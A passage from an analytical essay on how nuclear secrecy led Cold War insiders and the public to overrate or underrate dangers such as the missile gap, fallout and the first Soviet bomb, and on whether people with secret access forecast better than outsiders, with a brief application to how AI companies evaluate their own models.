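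Symington took the complaint to President Eisenhower, who had information that the senator lacked. The CIA had been flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union since 1956, and a radar in Turkey was tracking Soviet missile tests. Eisenhower had also asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap, and had learned how many of its assumptions were false. He told Symington only that the senator's sources could not know everything that senior officials knew, and Symington had no way to tell whether this was an evasion.

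Eisenhower had reason to keep the flights secret, since they violated Soviet airspace and admitting to them would have caused a diplomatic crisis and perhaps shown the Soviets how much the cameras could see. But the Soviets already knew about the flights and had complained vigorously, so their existence was a secret mainly from Americans and their allies.

Secrecy could also mislead people with partial access. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the Air Force's analysis of nuclear war. RAND's analysts then saw only the Air Force's estimates, or the even higher ones from Strategic Air Command. As a precaution, they checked whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they didn't know that some agencies expected just 50.

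Congress heard the forecasts change but could not see why. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the US. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets meant to build rather than what they could build. At a closed hearing a week later, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" for measuring the threat had changed. Dulles, the main witness, said the CIA did not know how many Soviet missiles had failed before launch. Symington asked whether he really didn't know or just didn't want to say. Dulles answered that his sources on failures were highly sensitive. This was true, but it could not have reassured anyone who already suspected him.

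### How the gap closed

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and the flights over Soviet territory ended. That August an American satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. The pictures were blurry at first, but by the summer of 1961 they showed that many suspected sites held no ICBMs. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had meanwhile reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs.

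The agencies took some time to accept this. In June they still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. Intelligence officials told the White House that this was "probably too high" in a memo of 6 September, which the State Department has published. On 21 September the agencies cut the figure to between 10 and 25, and only the Air Force still estimated about 50. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) also gives their explanation, which was that the first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and that Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model.

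With good photographs, the agencies could forecast quite well. In the same document, they predicted that the Soviets would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. Earlier estimates of these launchers had been about right, so Europeans had better reason to fear Soviet missiles than Americans did.

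The public got the news in a confused order. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, casually told reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the US. President Kennedy had just won an election partly by warning of a missile gap, and Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* describes the uproar that McNamara's remark caused. It quotes a Republican newspaper that called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". McNamara turned out to be right, but the agencies had not yet revised their formal estimate. They did so in September, and four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had long promoted the idea of a missile gap, printed the gist of the secret document. In October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the US was ahead.

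### Whose secrecy was to blame?

If Eisenhower had published the whole February 1960 estimate, readers would have learned that the government expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961. In 1957, the US had planned to have fewer than half that many missiles by then, so the estimate would have seemed to confirm a missile gap. Readers would also have learned that nobody had found a launch site, and might have noticed that the numbers rested on guesses about Soviet intentions. American secrecy hid this uncertainty, but most of the error came from Soviet secrecy. Even the Army and Navy, whose forecasts were the lowest, expected about 50 launchers in mid-1961, about twelve times the actual number.

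American secrecy also did little to prolong the mistake once the agencies had found it, because the correction leaked within a week. It did more harm between 1958 and 1960, when Eisenhower had good reasons for doubt but could not disclose them.

Historians have also explained the gap by arguing that the armed services exaggerated the threat to win money. The estimates did match the services' interests, since the Air Force, which wanted ICBMs, gave the highest, and the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. But the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was also badly wrong. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), puts the 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 at 200 for the Air Force and 150 for the CIA. These were too high by 196 and 146. On these figures, budgetary interest could account for about a quarter of the Air Force's error,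 or somewhat more if the Air Force's data also influenced the CIA.

Electoral politics came later and mostly spread an error that already existed. The secret estimates peaked in December 1957, nearly three years before the election. The issue suited Kennedy, who was already arguing that the country had stagnated, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves says Kennedy lied, because CIA briefers had told him during the campaign that there was no gap. This is hard to reconcile with the documents, which show that the CIA was then forecasting 150 Soviet launchers for the following summer. Reeves himself says the agency believed the Soviets had about 90 ICBMs. The briefers may instead have told Kennedy that American forces were strong enough overall. Eisenhower seems to have meant something similar when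 he assured Kennedy that there was no gap and pointed to the missiles on American submarines.

Soviet boasting probably mattered more. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. With Soviet secrecy alone, Americans might have guessed too low as easily as too high. Khrushchev's claims and the success of Sputnik pushed their guesses upwards. Khrushchev never showed anyone his missiles, but this was weak evidence of a bluff, because the Soviets hid nearly everything about their forces and had good reason to hide the location of missiles that an enemy could bomb. Without that general secrecy, Grossman's argument might have made his silence look suspicious, since he was so keen to look strong.

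In a 1968 review, CIA officer Howard Stoertz concluded that the estimates "contributed to" the crisis but did not cause it. He blamed Soviet successes and people who publicly compared estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. Stoertz had worked on the estimates in 1958, so he was not a neutral judge. He was right that the agencies never published their numbers, but politicians and officials on both sides used the conclusions anyway, usually leaving out the doubts that came with them.

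### What the fear of missiles led to

After Sputnik, the US government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once and paid for more science and engineering education. Strategic Air Command planned to spread its bombers over more bases and keep some in the air. The dispute also put pressure on Eisenhower to resume U-2 flights, which he had halted for 16 months. The U-2 that the Soviets shot down in May 1960 was looking for the missiles in question, and its loss wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later.

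The error's effect on the number of American missiles is harder to determine. The US eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs and kept building them long after September 1961, when the government knew it was ahead, so fear of a gap can't explain the whole buildup. But McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the US would not have needed such a large arsenal.

### The German bomb

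The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb was a mistake by insiders, since the public knew nothing about either side's project. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the physicists who urged the US to build a bomb, many of them refugees from the Nazis, assumed that Germany had a head start. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. But in June 1942, German leaders decided against a large bomb project because they expected it to take too long to affect the war and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The American project was only then becoming large, and in its most expensive year it cost about 0.4 percent of national output.

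Germany's secrecy caused this error, and better spying was the only likely remedy. More openness by the Allies would not have corrected it, and publishing what American physicists knew could even have persuaded the Germans that a bomb was practical. Planning for the worst case was more defensible here than in the missile gap, because Germany had the physicists and the motive, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic.

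In late 1944, American investigators following the armies through Europe found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Officials kept this largely secret from the scientists on the Allied bomb project, many of whom had joined to beat Hitler. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left when he learned that the Germans had given up. Most of his colleagues stayed even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, although about 70 scientists on the project signed a petition that July urging restraint in using the bomb against Japan. Without the fear of Germany, the US might have started later or spent much less. But by 1945 the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan, and sharing the Strasbourg finding would probably not have been enough to stop it.

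### The small American arsenal

In the late 1940s Americans knew that their country had atomic bombs but not how many. Figures that the government kept secret for decades show how few there were:

| Year | US nuclear stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

According to *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, an essay that draws on the historians David Rosenberg and McGeorge Bundy, the size of the growing nuclear stockpile was unknown to top decision-makers outside the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme. President Truman received no official figure until April 1947. It is unclear how many bombs the public imagined, but few people would have guessed that there were only 13 two years after Hiroshima.

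This error came entirely from American secrecy, and publishing a single number would have corrected it. Americans who imagined a large arsenal probably felt safer than they should have, while people in countries that the US might bomb had reason to feel more threatened. The US government benefited from that fear abroad. During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, it sent B-29 bombers to Britain, and many people assumed that the planes could deliver atomic bombs, although they lacked the necessary modifications. The US exploited its secrecy much as Khrushchev later exploited his, and it could not have told its citizens the truth without also telling Stalin.

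Ignorance of the numbers also affected policy inside the government. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* attributes two problems to poor internal communication: war plans that the military drew up with little outside criticism, and an arsenal of about 18,000 weapons by 1960, far more than Eisenhower's strategy required. Secrecy probably made those plans harder to challenge. But the Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Korean War a year later gave the government strong reasons to build many more bombs, and it would probably have done so even if everyone in Congress had known how many there were.

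## When did nuclear secrecy make the danger look too small?

Fallout is radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion lifts into the air and that falls over the following hours, days or months. For nearly ten years after Hiroshima, most Americans had little idea how far it could spread or how many people it could kill. Their government hid some of what it knew about radiation but had also failed to find out a good deal, and it is often hard to tell whether secrecy or ignorance was to blame.

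### Radiation after Hiroshima

Malloy's *A Very Pleasant Way to Die* describes a Hiroshima doctor, Michihiko Hachiya, whose patients were vomiting and losing their appetites. On 17 August 1945, eleven days after the bombing, he began to find small haemorrhages under their skin. These were symptoms of radiation sickness, and Tokyo radio soon reported that people were dying mysteriously.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought such reports were propaganda. On 25 August he telephoned Lieutenant Colonel Rea at the hospital in Oak Ridge, the project's uranium-producing town. According to the *Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea* (1945), Groves complained that the Japanese were trying "to create sympathy" and that an American had started them off. Rea advised him to "get some big-wig to put a counter-statement in the paper".

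On 28 November 1945, Groves testified before the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy. He said that radiation had injured people only at the moment of the explosion, and that those who died of it more slowly did not suffer unduly. He added that he had heard it was "a very pleasant way to die". *When Shady Groves Mocked Radiation Effects*, a post on an antiwar site, notes that the New York Times and the Washington Post covered the hearings but left out what he said about radiation.

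Groves may have believed some of this at first. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, says the Japanese reports confounded the project's leaders. Many of them had assumed that the blast would kill anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose of radiation. But by November the project's own doctors had examined survivors in Japan, so Groves had little excuse for not knowing better.

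Secrecy later let officials hide embarrassing facts about radiation. *How nuclear information has been hidden*, Harris's (2021) review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, says that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) covertly began to restrict information that "might have an adverse effect on the position of the commission". This included information about experiments in which American scientists injected patients with plutonium without their consent.

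### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the US exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), planners expected a yield of 6 megatons, equivalent to six million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. The fireball touched the reef and threw up a huge amount of radioactive coral, much of which fell on inhabited islands to the east.

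*The Bravo Accident* counts 239 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen who received significant exposure. Later estimates put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The people of Rongelap Atoll lived at its southern end, where the AEC estimated a dose of about 150 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) over 36 hours. At the northern end, slightly closer to the explosion, the dose was 2,300 roentgens, enough to have killed them all.

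The US had announced only that it would hold tests in the Pacific that year. The public learned about the fallout because of the fishermen on the Lucky Dragon, which had been 14 miles outside the official danger zone. The navy had drawn that zone to keep spies away, not to protect health. The boat reached port on 14 March with a sick crew and a hold full of tuna. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes how the biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki took a radiation meter to the Osaka fish market, where some of the catch had gone. A normal fish might give 20 or 30 counts a minute. Some of the tuna gave 2,000, and one reading was 60,000.

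At a press conference on 31 March, Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, alarmed the public by saying that a hydrogen bomb could "take out a city", but much of what he said about the fallout was misleading. He wrongly placed the Lucky Dragon inside the danger zone. The government also blamed an unexpected change in the wind for the fallout. *The Bravo Accident* repeats this explanation, but also records that by midnight before the test, forecasters had downgraded the outlook to unfavourable and the task force had ordered its own ships 50 miles further out. A 2013 government study attributed the nearby fallout to the volcano-like nature of the explosion.

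Documents from the National Security Archive show that officials kept quiet about much of what followed. For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the fishermen's doctors what the radioactive ash contained. In May 1954, four months before one of the fishermen died, the AEC's medical staff thought it "unwise to assume at this point that all will recover". The AEC sent this assessment to its congressional oversight committee and asked the members not to publicise it. In July, after a West Coast cannery found radioactive tuna from Japan, the State Department decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo.

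American officials also underrated the danger among themselves. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* (2024) quotes a weapons designer as saying, "We didn't know what the hell we were doing." The first estimates of the fishermen's exposure were around 70 roentgens. Merrill Eisenbud, the AEC's health and safety chief, warned that the true dose could be much higher, and later research put it at 290.

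### What outsiders worked out

The AEC published its fallout figures on 15 February 1955, eleven and a half months after the Bravo test. Strauss (1955), in *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, said that the test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that people there might have had to leave or take shelter to survive. Fallout would have threatened the lives of nearly everyone who stayed outdoors within about 140 miles downwind, and of about half of those at 160 miles.

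Americans already knew roughly what blast could do, but that knowledge was little help in judging the reach of fallout, as a simple calculation shows. A 20-kiloton bomb like the early ones destroys or badly damages houses within about a mile, and that distance grows with the cube root of the yield. The Bravo test was 750 times as powerful, so its blast would do the same damage within about nine miles, an area of about 260 square miles. Its dangerous fallout covered an area 27 times as large.

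About a week before the AEC's announcement, Ralph Lapp, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, described the danger of fallout in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He had no access to the AEC's data, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Fall-Out* (1955) reports that he used unclassified information to estimate a danger area of about 10,000 square miles per bomb. He also calculated that 28 bombs could make the industrial heart of the US, where 50 million people lived, uninhabitable. Lapp and the AEC may have defined the danger area differently, but his estimate was only about 40 percent higher than theirs, a small error compared with ignoring fallout.

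Outsiders could do this because fallout leaves physical evidence. Japan had no atomic secrecy law, so when its scientists analysed the ash from the Lucky Dragon, the results reached the press. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos, concluded from such evidence that most of Bravo's energy came from splitting uranium. A casing of ordinary uranium around the hydrogen fuel made the bomb more powerful and greatly increased its radioactive fallout.

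Soviet use of the AEC's report also shows why the AEC had hesitated to publish it. In August 1955 the Soviet scientist Emanuel (1955), in *Regarding the Nature of the Fallout Path of the Hydrogen Bomb*, compared the report's radiation doses with fallout from Soviet tests. If only a half-megaton atomic trigger had produced the fallout, the dose 300 kilometres away should have been 23 times lower than it was. Doses predicted on the assumption that splitting atoms supplied all the energy almost matched the published ones. Emanuel concluded that Rotblat was right. The Soviets probably learned little new from this, since they tested a similar bomb three months later, but the AEC could not have counted on that.

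### Iodine in milk

Strauss gave the Soviet bomb as the reason for telling Americans about fallout. In the same report, the AEC called the radioactive iodine and strontium that its own tests had spread beyond the test areas "insignificant". Treating fallout from an attack as more dangerous than fallout from the tests had some basis in physics, since an attack might involve many large bombs exploding at ground level, while the tests in Nevada were small. But the AEC was wrong to describe the iodine from its tests as insignificant.

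Iodine-131 falls on pasture, cows eat the grass, and people drink the milk. The iodine then collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck. Children drink more milk and have smaller thyroids, so they receive larger doses than an average for the whole population would suggest. The Atomic Energy Commission told makers of photographic film where fallout might land, because it could spoil their film, but it did not warn dairies or parents.

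The National Cancer Institute finally estimated the exposure from 90 Nevada tests in *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997). According to CancerNetwork, the average thyroid dose was 2 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) for the 160 million people living in the contiguous US at the time of the tests, and up to about 16 rads in the worst-affected counties. Ortmeyer and Makhijani write in *Let Them Drink Milk* (1997) that children received 15 to 70 times as much radiation as officials had previously reported to Congress. Estimates of the extra thyroid cancers range from 11,300 to 212,000, with a central figure of 49,000.

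The dose to the population as a whole is more certain than the number of cancers. In 1999 a National Academies committee found the estimate of the total dose sound, but thought the estimates for single counties were probably too uncertain to tell individuals what dose they had received. Better measurements at the time would have helped, because iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days and nobody could measure it decades later.

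But classification can't explain the whole delay. Congress requested the study in January 1983. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (1998) said that the Institute had essentially finished it as early as 1990, while The Spokesman-Review's *Fallout Study Mishandled, Says Report* gives the date as 1992. Senate investigators found that the Institute, a health agency with no weapons program to protect, had "virtually shelved" the study.

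### Goldsboro, Kyshtym and fire

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Newspapers reported the crash, and the Air Force told them there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion. But one of the bombs had gone through most of the steps needed to detonate it. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, wrote in a 1969 memo that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The public first saw the memo in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

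Outsiders had heard a similar story long before. Lapp wrote in a 1962 book that five of the bomb's six safety devices had failed. Jones, commenting on this passage, put the figure at three out of four. Lapp was right about the danger despite getting the details wrong, but his readers had no way to check either his account or the Air Force's denial.

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away and told the public nothing. The CIA heard about an accident within a few years but did not publicise it. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in a British magazine, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its files the next year. Medvedev then pieced together more of the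 story from Soviet studies of plants and animals in contaminated areas, which had omitted the source of the radioactivity. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989.

The CIA stayed silent even though the story would have embarrassed the Soviets, which suggests that governments don't always exaggerate an enemy's dangers. The agency may have been protecting its sources. Critics have suspected that it also wanted to avoid frightening Americans about their own nuclear plants, but nobody has proved this.

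Insiders underestimated the danger from fire too. The sociologist Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that for decades American war planners calculated the damage from nuclear weapons using blast alone, although fire had destroyed much of Hiroshima and a large modern bomb can burn a far greater area than it flattens. The public got a similar picture from the AEC's 1955 report, which acknowledged that heat could set buildings alight but, when describing the main dangers to people, blamed fires on "broken gas and electric lines or overturned stoves".

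Eden attributes the omission of fire damage more to organisations than to secrecy. The military had experts, data and formulas for blast, and considered fire too unpredictable to calculate. Classification probably prolonged the mistake, since few outside physicists could see what the planners had left out. The omission also gave the planners a reason to ask for more weapons, because each bomb seemed to destroy less than it would.

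### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American forecasters had expected. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) collects some of the predictions. Groves told Congress it would take the Soviets twenty years. In 1948 many experts on the Soviet Union predicted five to ten more years, and many scientists expected a bomb in 1952, though some thought 1970. The shortest forecasts were the most accurate. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, told the secretary of war that another advanced country could catch up in three or four years.

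Bush, Conant and Groves all knew the secrets of the bomb, so differences in access can't explain their disagreement. According to War on the Rocks, Groves doubted whether Soviet industry could support the work. He knew better than anyone how much industry the American bomb had needed, and this may have misled him. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement.

The CIA's forecasts became less accurate as its analysts did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in October 1946 the analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The agency's July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called mid-1950 "remotely possible" and mid-1953 the most probable date. The agency had learned that Soviet leaders were seriously worried by a lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

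A joint committee of the CIA, the AEC, the State Department and the armed services gave the same dates on 1 July 1949, eight weeks before the test. A State Department official explained in a covering note that the committee assumed the Soviets would solve their problems reasonably fast, because military planners used these estimates and wanted to be on the safe side. He also thought that reliable intelligence was now confirming earlier educated guesses. The forecast was supposed to err on the early side, but it was still nearly four years late. An Air Force intelligence paper from that July, published by Burr (2009), reached the same conclusion as the others, although Marginal Revolution credits the Air Force with getting the date right.

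The main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. The Soviets had little high-grade ore, and the US and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere, so analysts assumed that a shortage would hold the Soviets back. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the US was making only three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure was useful only for producing uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make about 60 tons of it. The analysts noticed that this implied two large reactors, but they trusted prewar geological surveys more than their source and concluded that the Soviets did not have enough ore to run them. In fact, the Soviets were already mining low-grade ore in the Urals.

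American secrecy made the estimate harder to check. The law barred officials from telling even the British how much uranium a bomb needed, so the two governments could compare information only on Soviet mining and ore stocks. In 1948 British intelligence, which also relied on the supposed uranium shortage, forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. That was about 16 months too late, compared with almost four years for the American estimate.

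### The "atomic secret"

Many Americans thought the bomb depended on a single secret, such as a formula, which the US could keep in a safe. If so, the American monopoly would last until somebody stole the secret. But physicists in several countries already understood nuclear fission, and the hard part was making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Bernstein points out in *Secrets* that this difficulty was the main thing the Smyth Report revealed in 1945. The most useful secret, that an atomic bomb would work, had been public since Hiroshima.

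Anyone who read the Smyth Report could have seen that there was no single secret to the bomb. But the government was also threatening people with prison or even execution for revealing nuclear information, which must have made it hard to believe that the information was of limited value. Forecasters seldom gave belief in a single secret as a reason for their estimates, so it is difficult to say how much longer it made people expect the American monopoly to last. Groves and the CIA's analysts did not believe the bomb depended on a secret formula, but they made a related mistake when they saw uranium as the one thing the Soviets needed and the West could withhold.

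Soviet spies stole some real secrets from the Manhattan Project. As late as July 1950, the CIA doubted that the Soviets had gained anything from this spying, although Burr says it saved them a year or two. Without it, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, and the date in the American estimate would still have been too late by about two years or more.

An American plane picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test on 3 September. On 20 September, CIA analysts who had not yet heard the news issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. By early October, Air Force intelligence was overestimating the Soviets, projecting that they could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern US. Even at the end of 1951, the Soviets had only a handful of bombs they could deliver.

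### Whose danger was it?

The idea that secrecy hides the dangers a government creates and exaggerates those that come from its enemies explains only some of these errors. It fits fallout, Goldsboro and the missile gap, but not the first Soviet bomb, when Americans underrated an enemy, or the American arsenal of the late 1940s, which was probably smaller than most people imagined. Kyshtym fits only in part, because the Soviet government hid the accident from its citizens but Americans didn't exaggerate it.

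What the people keeping the secret wanted others to believe seems to be a better guide.

| Case | Whose danger | What the secret-keeper wanted people to think | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from US tests | American | the tests were safe | too low |
| Goldsboro | American | the bombs were safe | too low |
| Kyshtym | Soviet | nothing had happened | too low |
| First Soviet bomb | Soviet | no bomb was close | too low |
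| Missile gap | Soviet | the Soviets had many missiles | too high |
| US stockpile, late 1940s | American | the US had plenty of bombs | too high |

Burr says that Stalin wanted to keep the 1949 test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own programme. Ten years later, Khrushchev wanted to deter them with missiles he didn't have. Soviet secrecy was strict in both periods, but Americans underestimated Soviet capabilities in 1949 and overestimated them a decade later. Strauss's 1954 press conference shows both motives. He was willing to frighten people about what the bomb could do to a city, which might deter an enemy, but he played down the fallout, which could have led to a ban on testing.

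This pattern also has exceptions. The Allies overestimated the German bomb project even though Germany had not boasted about it. Motives are also easy to assign once the outcome is known, and six famous cases are a small sample.

Some false reassurances seem to have lasted longer than others partly because outsiders could not measure any trace of the danger. The Bravo test contaminated fish that anyone with a radiation meter could test, and the US government had to publish its figures within a year. The contamination from Kyshtym stayed inside a closed country, and evidence of it appeared years later in Soviet biology papers. At Goldsboro, outsiders could see a crashed bomber but could not tell how close the bomb had come to exploding.

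The historical record probably undercounts cases in which secrecy made the nuclear danger look too small. False alarms tend to come to light eventually, as when feared missiles are never found, but a danger that never caused visible harm can stay secret indefinitely. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) reports that the US government disclosed only at the end of the Cold War that it had never officially announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests.

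## Do people with secret access forecast better than outsiders?

The CIA's analysts had secret intelligence when they forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb, and they were still wrong by almost four years. One failure can't show whether access usually helps. A fair test would ask insiders and outsiders the same questions, record their answers as probabilities, and compare both with what happened. Intelligence agencies seldom make such a test possible. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that US agencies do not systematically check how accurate their estimates are.

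The closest thing to a fair test came from two projects that the agencies sponsored between 2010 and 2020, described by Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022). One was the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where government staff with clearances, the only people allowed to take part, traded contracts that paid out if an event happened. The price of a contract served as the group's probability for that event. The other was a public forecasting tournament for university teams, whose volunteers had no secret information. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament and each year named the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers "superforecasters".

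### The "30 percent" claim

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a statement that the project beat the analysts' market "by 25 or 30 percent", although the analysts had classified information. After someone leaked the result to columnist David Ignatius, it became a popular story about superforecasters who read the news and outperformed spies.

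The percentage seems to refer to the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster can be "30 percent better" by giving an event that then happens a 75 percent chance instead of 70, which lowers the score from 0.09 to 0.0625, or by 31 percent.

The claim is based on a study by Goldstein and colleagues, which compared forecasts on 139 geopolitical questions. The Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts had an error score 34.7 percent lower than that of the analysts' market. It gave more weight to volunteers with good records, relevant expertise and certain psychological traits, then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, by the research consultancy Arb (2022), argued that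 this method explained part of the gap. The project also ran its own prediction market without secret information, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse.

When both groups used a market, access to secrets made little measurable difference. This is still surprising, but it differs from the popular story. Goldstein and colleagues never tested superforecasters on their own. The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, as a representative of Good Judgment confirmed after Arb published its review. The researchers also chose the winning method after seeing the results, though they reported that several other methods came within 2 percent of it.

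Arb found a flaw in the scoring rule too. The researchers scored each forecast daily and averaged over the days that a question was open, which can reward exaggeration. Suppose a question asks whether a ceasefire will collapse within 100 days, and a forecaster sees a 20 percent chance of collapse on the first day and none afterwards. If it collapses, the question closes and the score depends only on the first day's forecast. If it holds, the forecaster can say zero for the other 99 days, and the first day's error makes up only one hundredth of the average. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by saying 96 percent on the first day instead of 20. The project's volunteers earned their scores under this rule while the traders in both markets did not, so the rule may have made the volunteers look better than they were.

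The analysts had disadvantages unrelated to secrecy. A researcher who co-wrote a University of Pennsylvania white paper on forecasting noted in a reply to Arb that analysts specialise, and that nobody knows whether those in the market stuck to their own subjects. An expert on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Secrecy may also have hurt their forecasts, because a market open only to people with clearances has few traders, and markets with few traders set poor prices.

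Most intelligence forecasts appear in written reports rather than prediction markets. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had analysts read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied. The intelligence community's internal prediction market was more accurate than the reports, and reading the reports did not improve the readers' own forecasts on average. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, Mandel (2019) objected that the study may have measured the readers' forecasting skill rather than the accuracy of the reports. There were only five readers, and the accuracy of their own forecasts had a 0.98 correlation with the accuracy of the forecasts they inferred from the reports.

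Secret access still seems to help a lot when it gives a direct view of a hidden fact, and much less when it consists of other people's secret opinions about the future. The satellite photographs of 1961, for example, showed things about Soviet missiles that nobody could have learned from newspapers. The tournament's questions were ones the public had some information about. Warren Hatch, who runs the company that grew out of the project, told Popular Science in *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* that its forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, such as when leaders base decisions on classified data.

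### How access can mislead

In late 1968 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War, warned Henry Kissinger, soon to be President Nixon's national security adviser, about the effects of having access to secrets. According to his 2002 memoir, Ellsberg predicted that the secrets would exhilarate Kissinger at first, and then make him feel foolish for having written about foreign policy without them. Within weeks he would start to think everyone who lacked them was a fool. He would find it hard to learn from people without clearances, however much they knew, because he would keep wondering what they would say if they had seen what he had. It would take him some years to notice how often the secret information was incomplete or wrong.

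This is one man's recollection of a conversation more than thirty years earlier, but it fits the experiment in which students rated a government paper more highly when they thought it had been secret. It also describes how an insider who overrates secret evidence underrates good public evidence. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority may have made this mistake in 1976, when he dismissed Zhores Medvedev's account of the Kyshtym explosion.

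In his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that open science corrects itself because anyone who doubts a technical claim can examine the evidence and publish an objection. In a secret project, only a few people can see the evidence, and the project's managers help choose them. The side with more political power then tends to win technical disputes. Public debate also becomes a contest between rival authorities whose evidence outsiders can't check.

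The history of the missile gap only partly supports him. The Air Force's bomber estimates helped its case for a larger budget, but the CIA economists who corrected them also worked in secret. Secret institutions can evidently correct themselves if they contain rivals who can see the same evidence. A single company developing an AI model may have no such rivals inside it.

An AI company's judgments can also rest on very few people. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. They knew the model far better than any outsider did, but they were judging their employer's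 product.

Compartments restrict each insider to the secrets needed for a particular job, so an insider on one subject can be an outsider on another without realising it. RAND's analysts, for example, studied nuclear war full time without knowing how low some agencies' missile estimates were. People who have only some of the secrets may see no need to look for other evidence, as someone who knows they are uninformed usually would.

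### How much outsiders can infer

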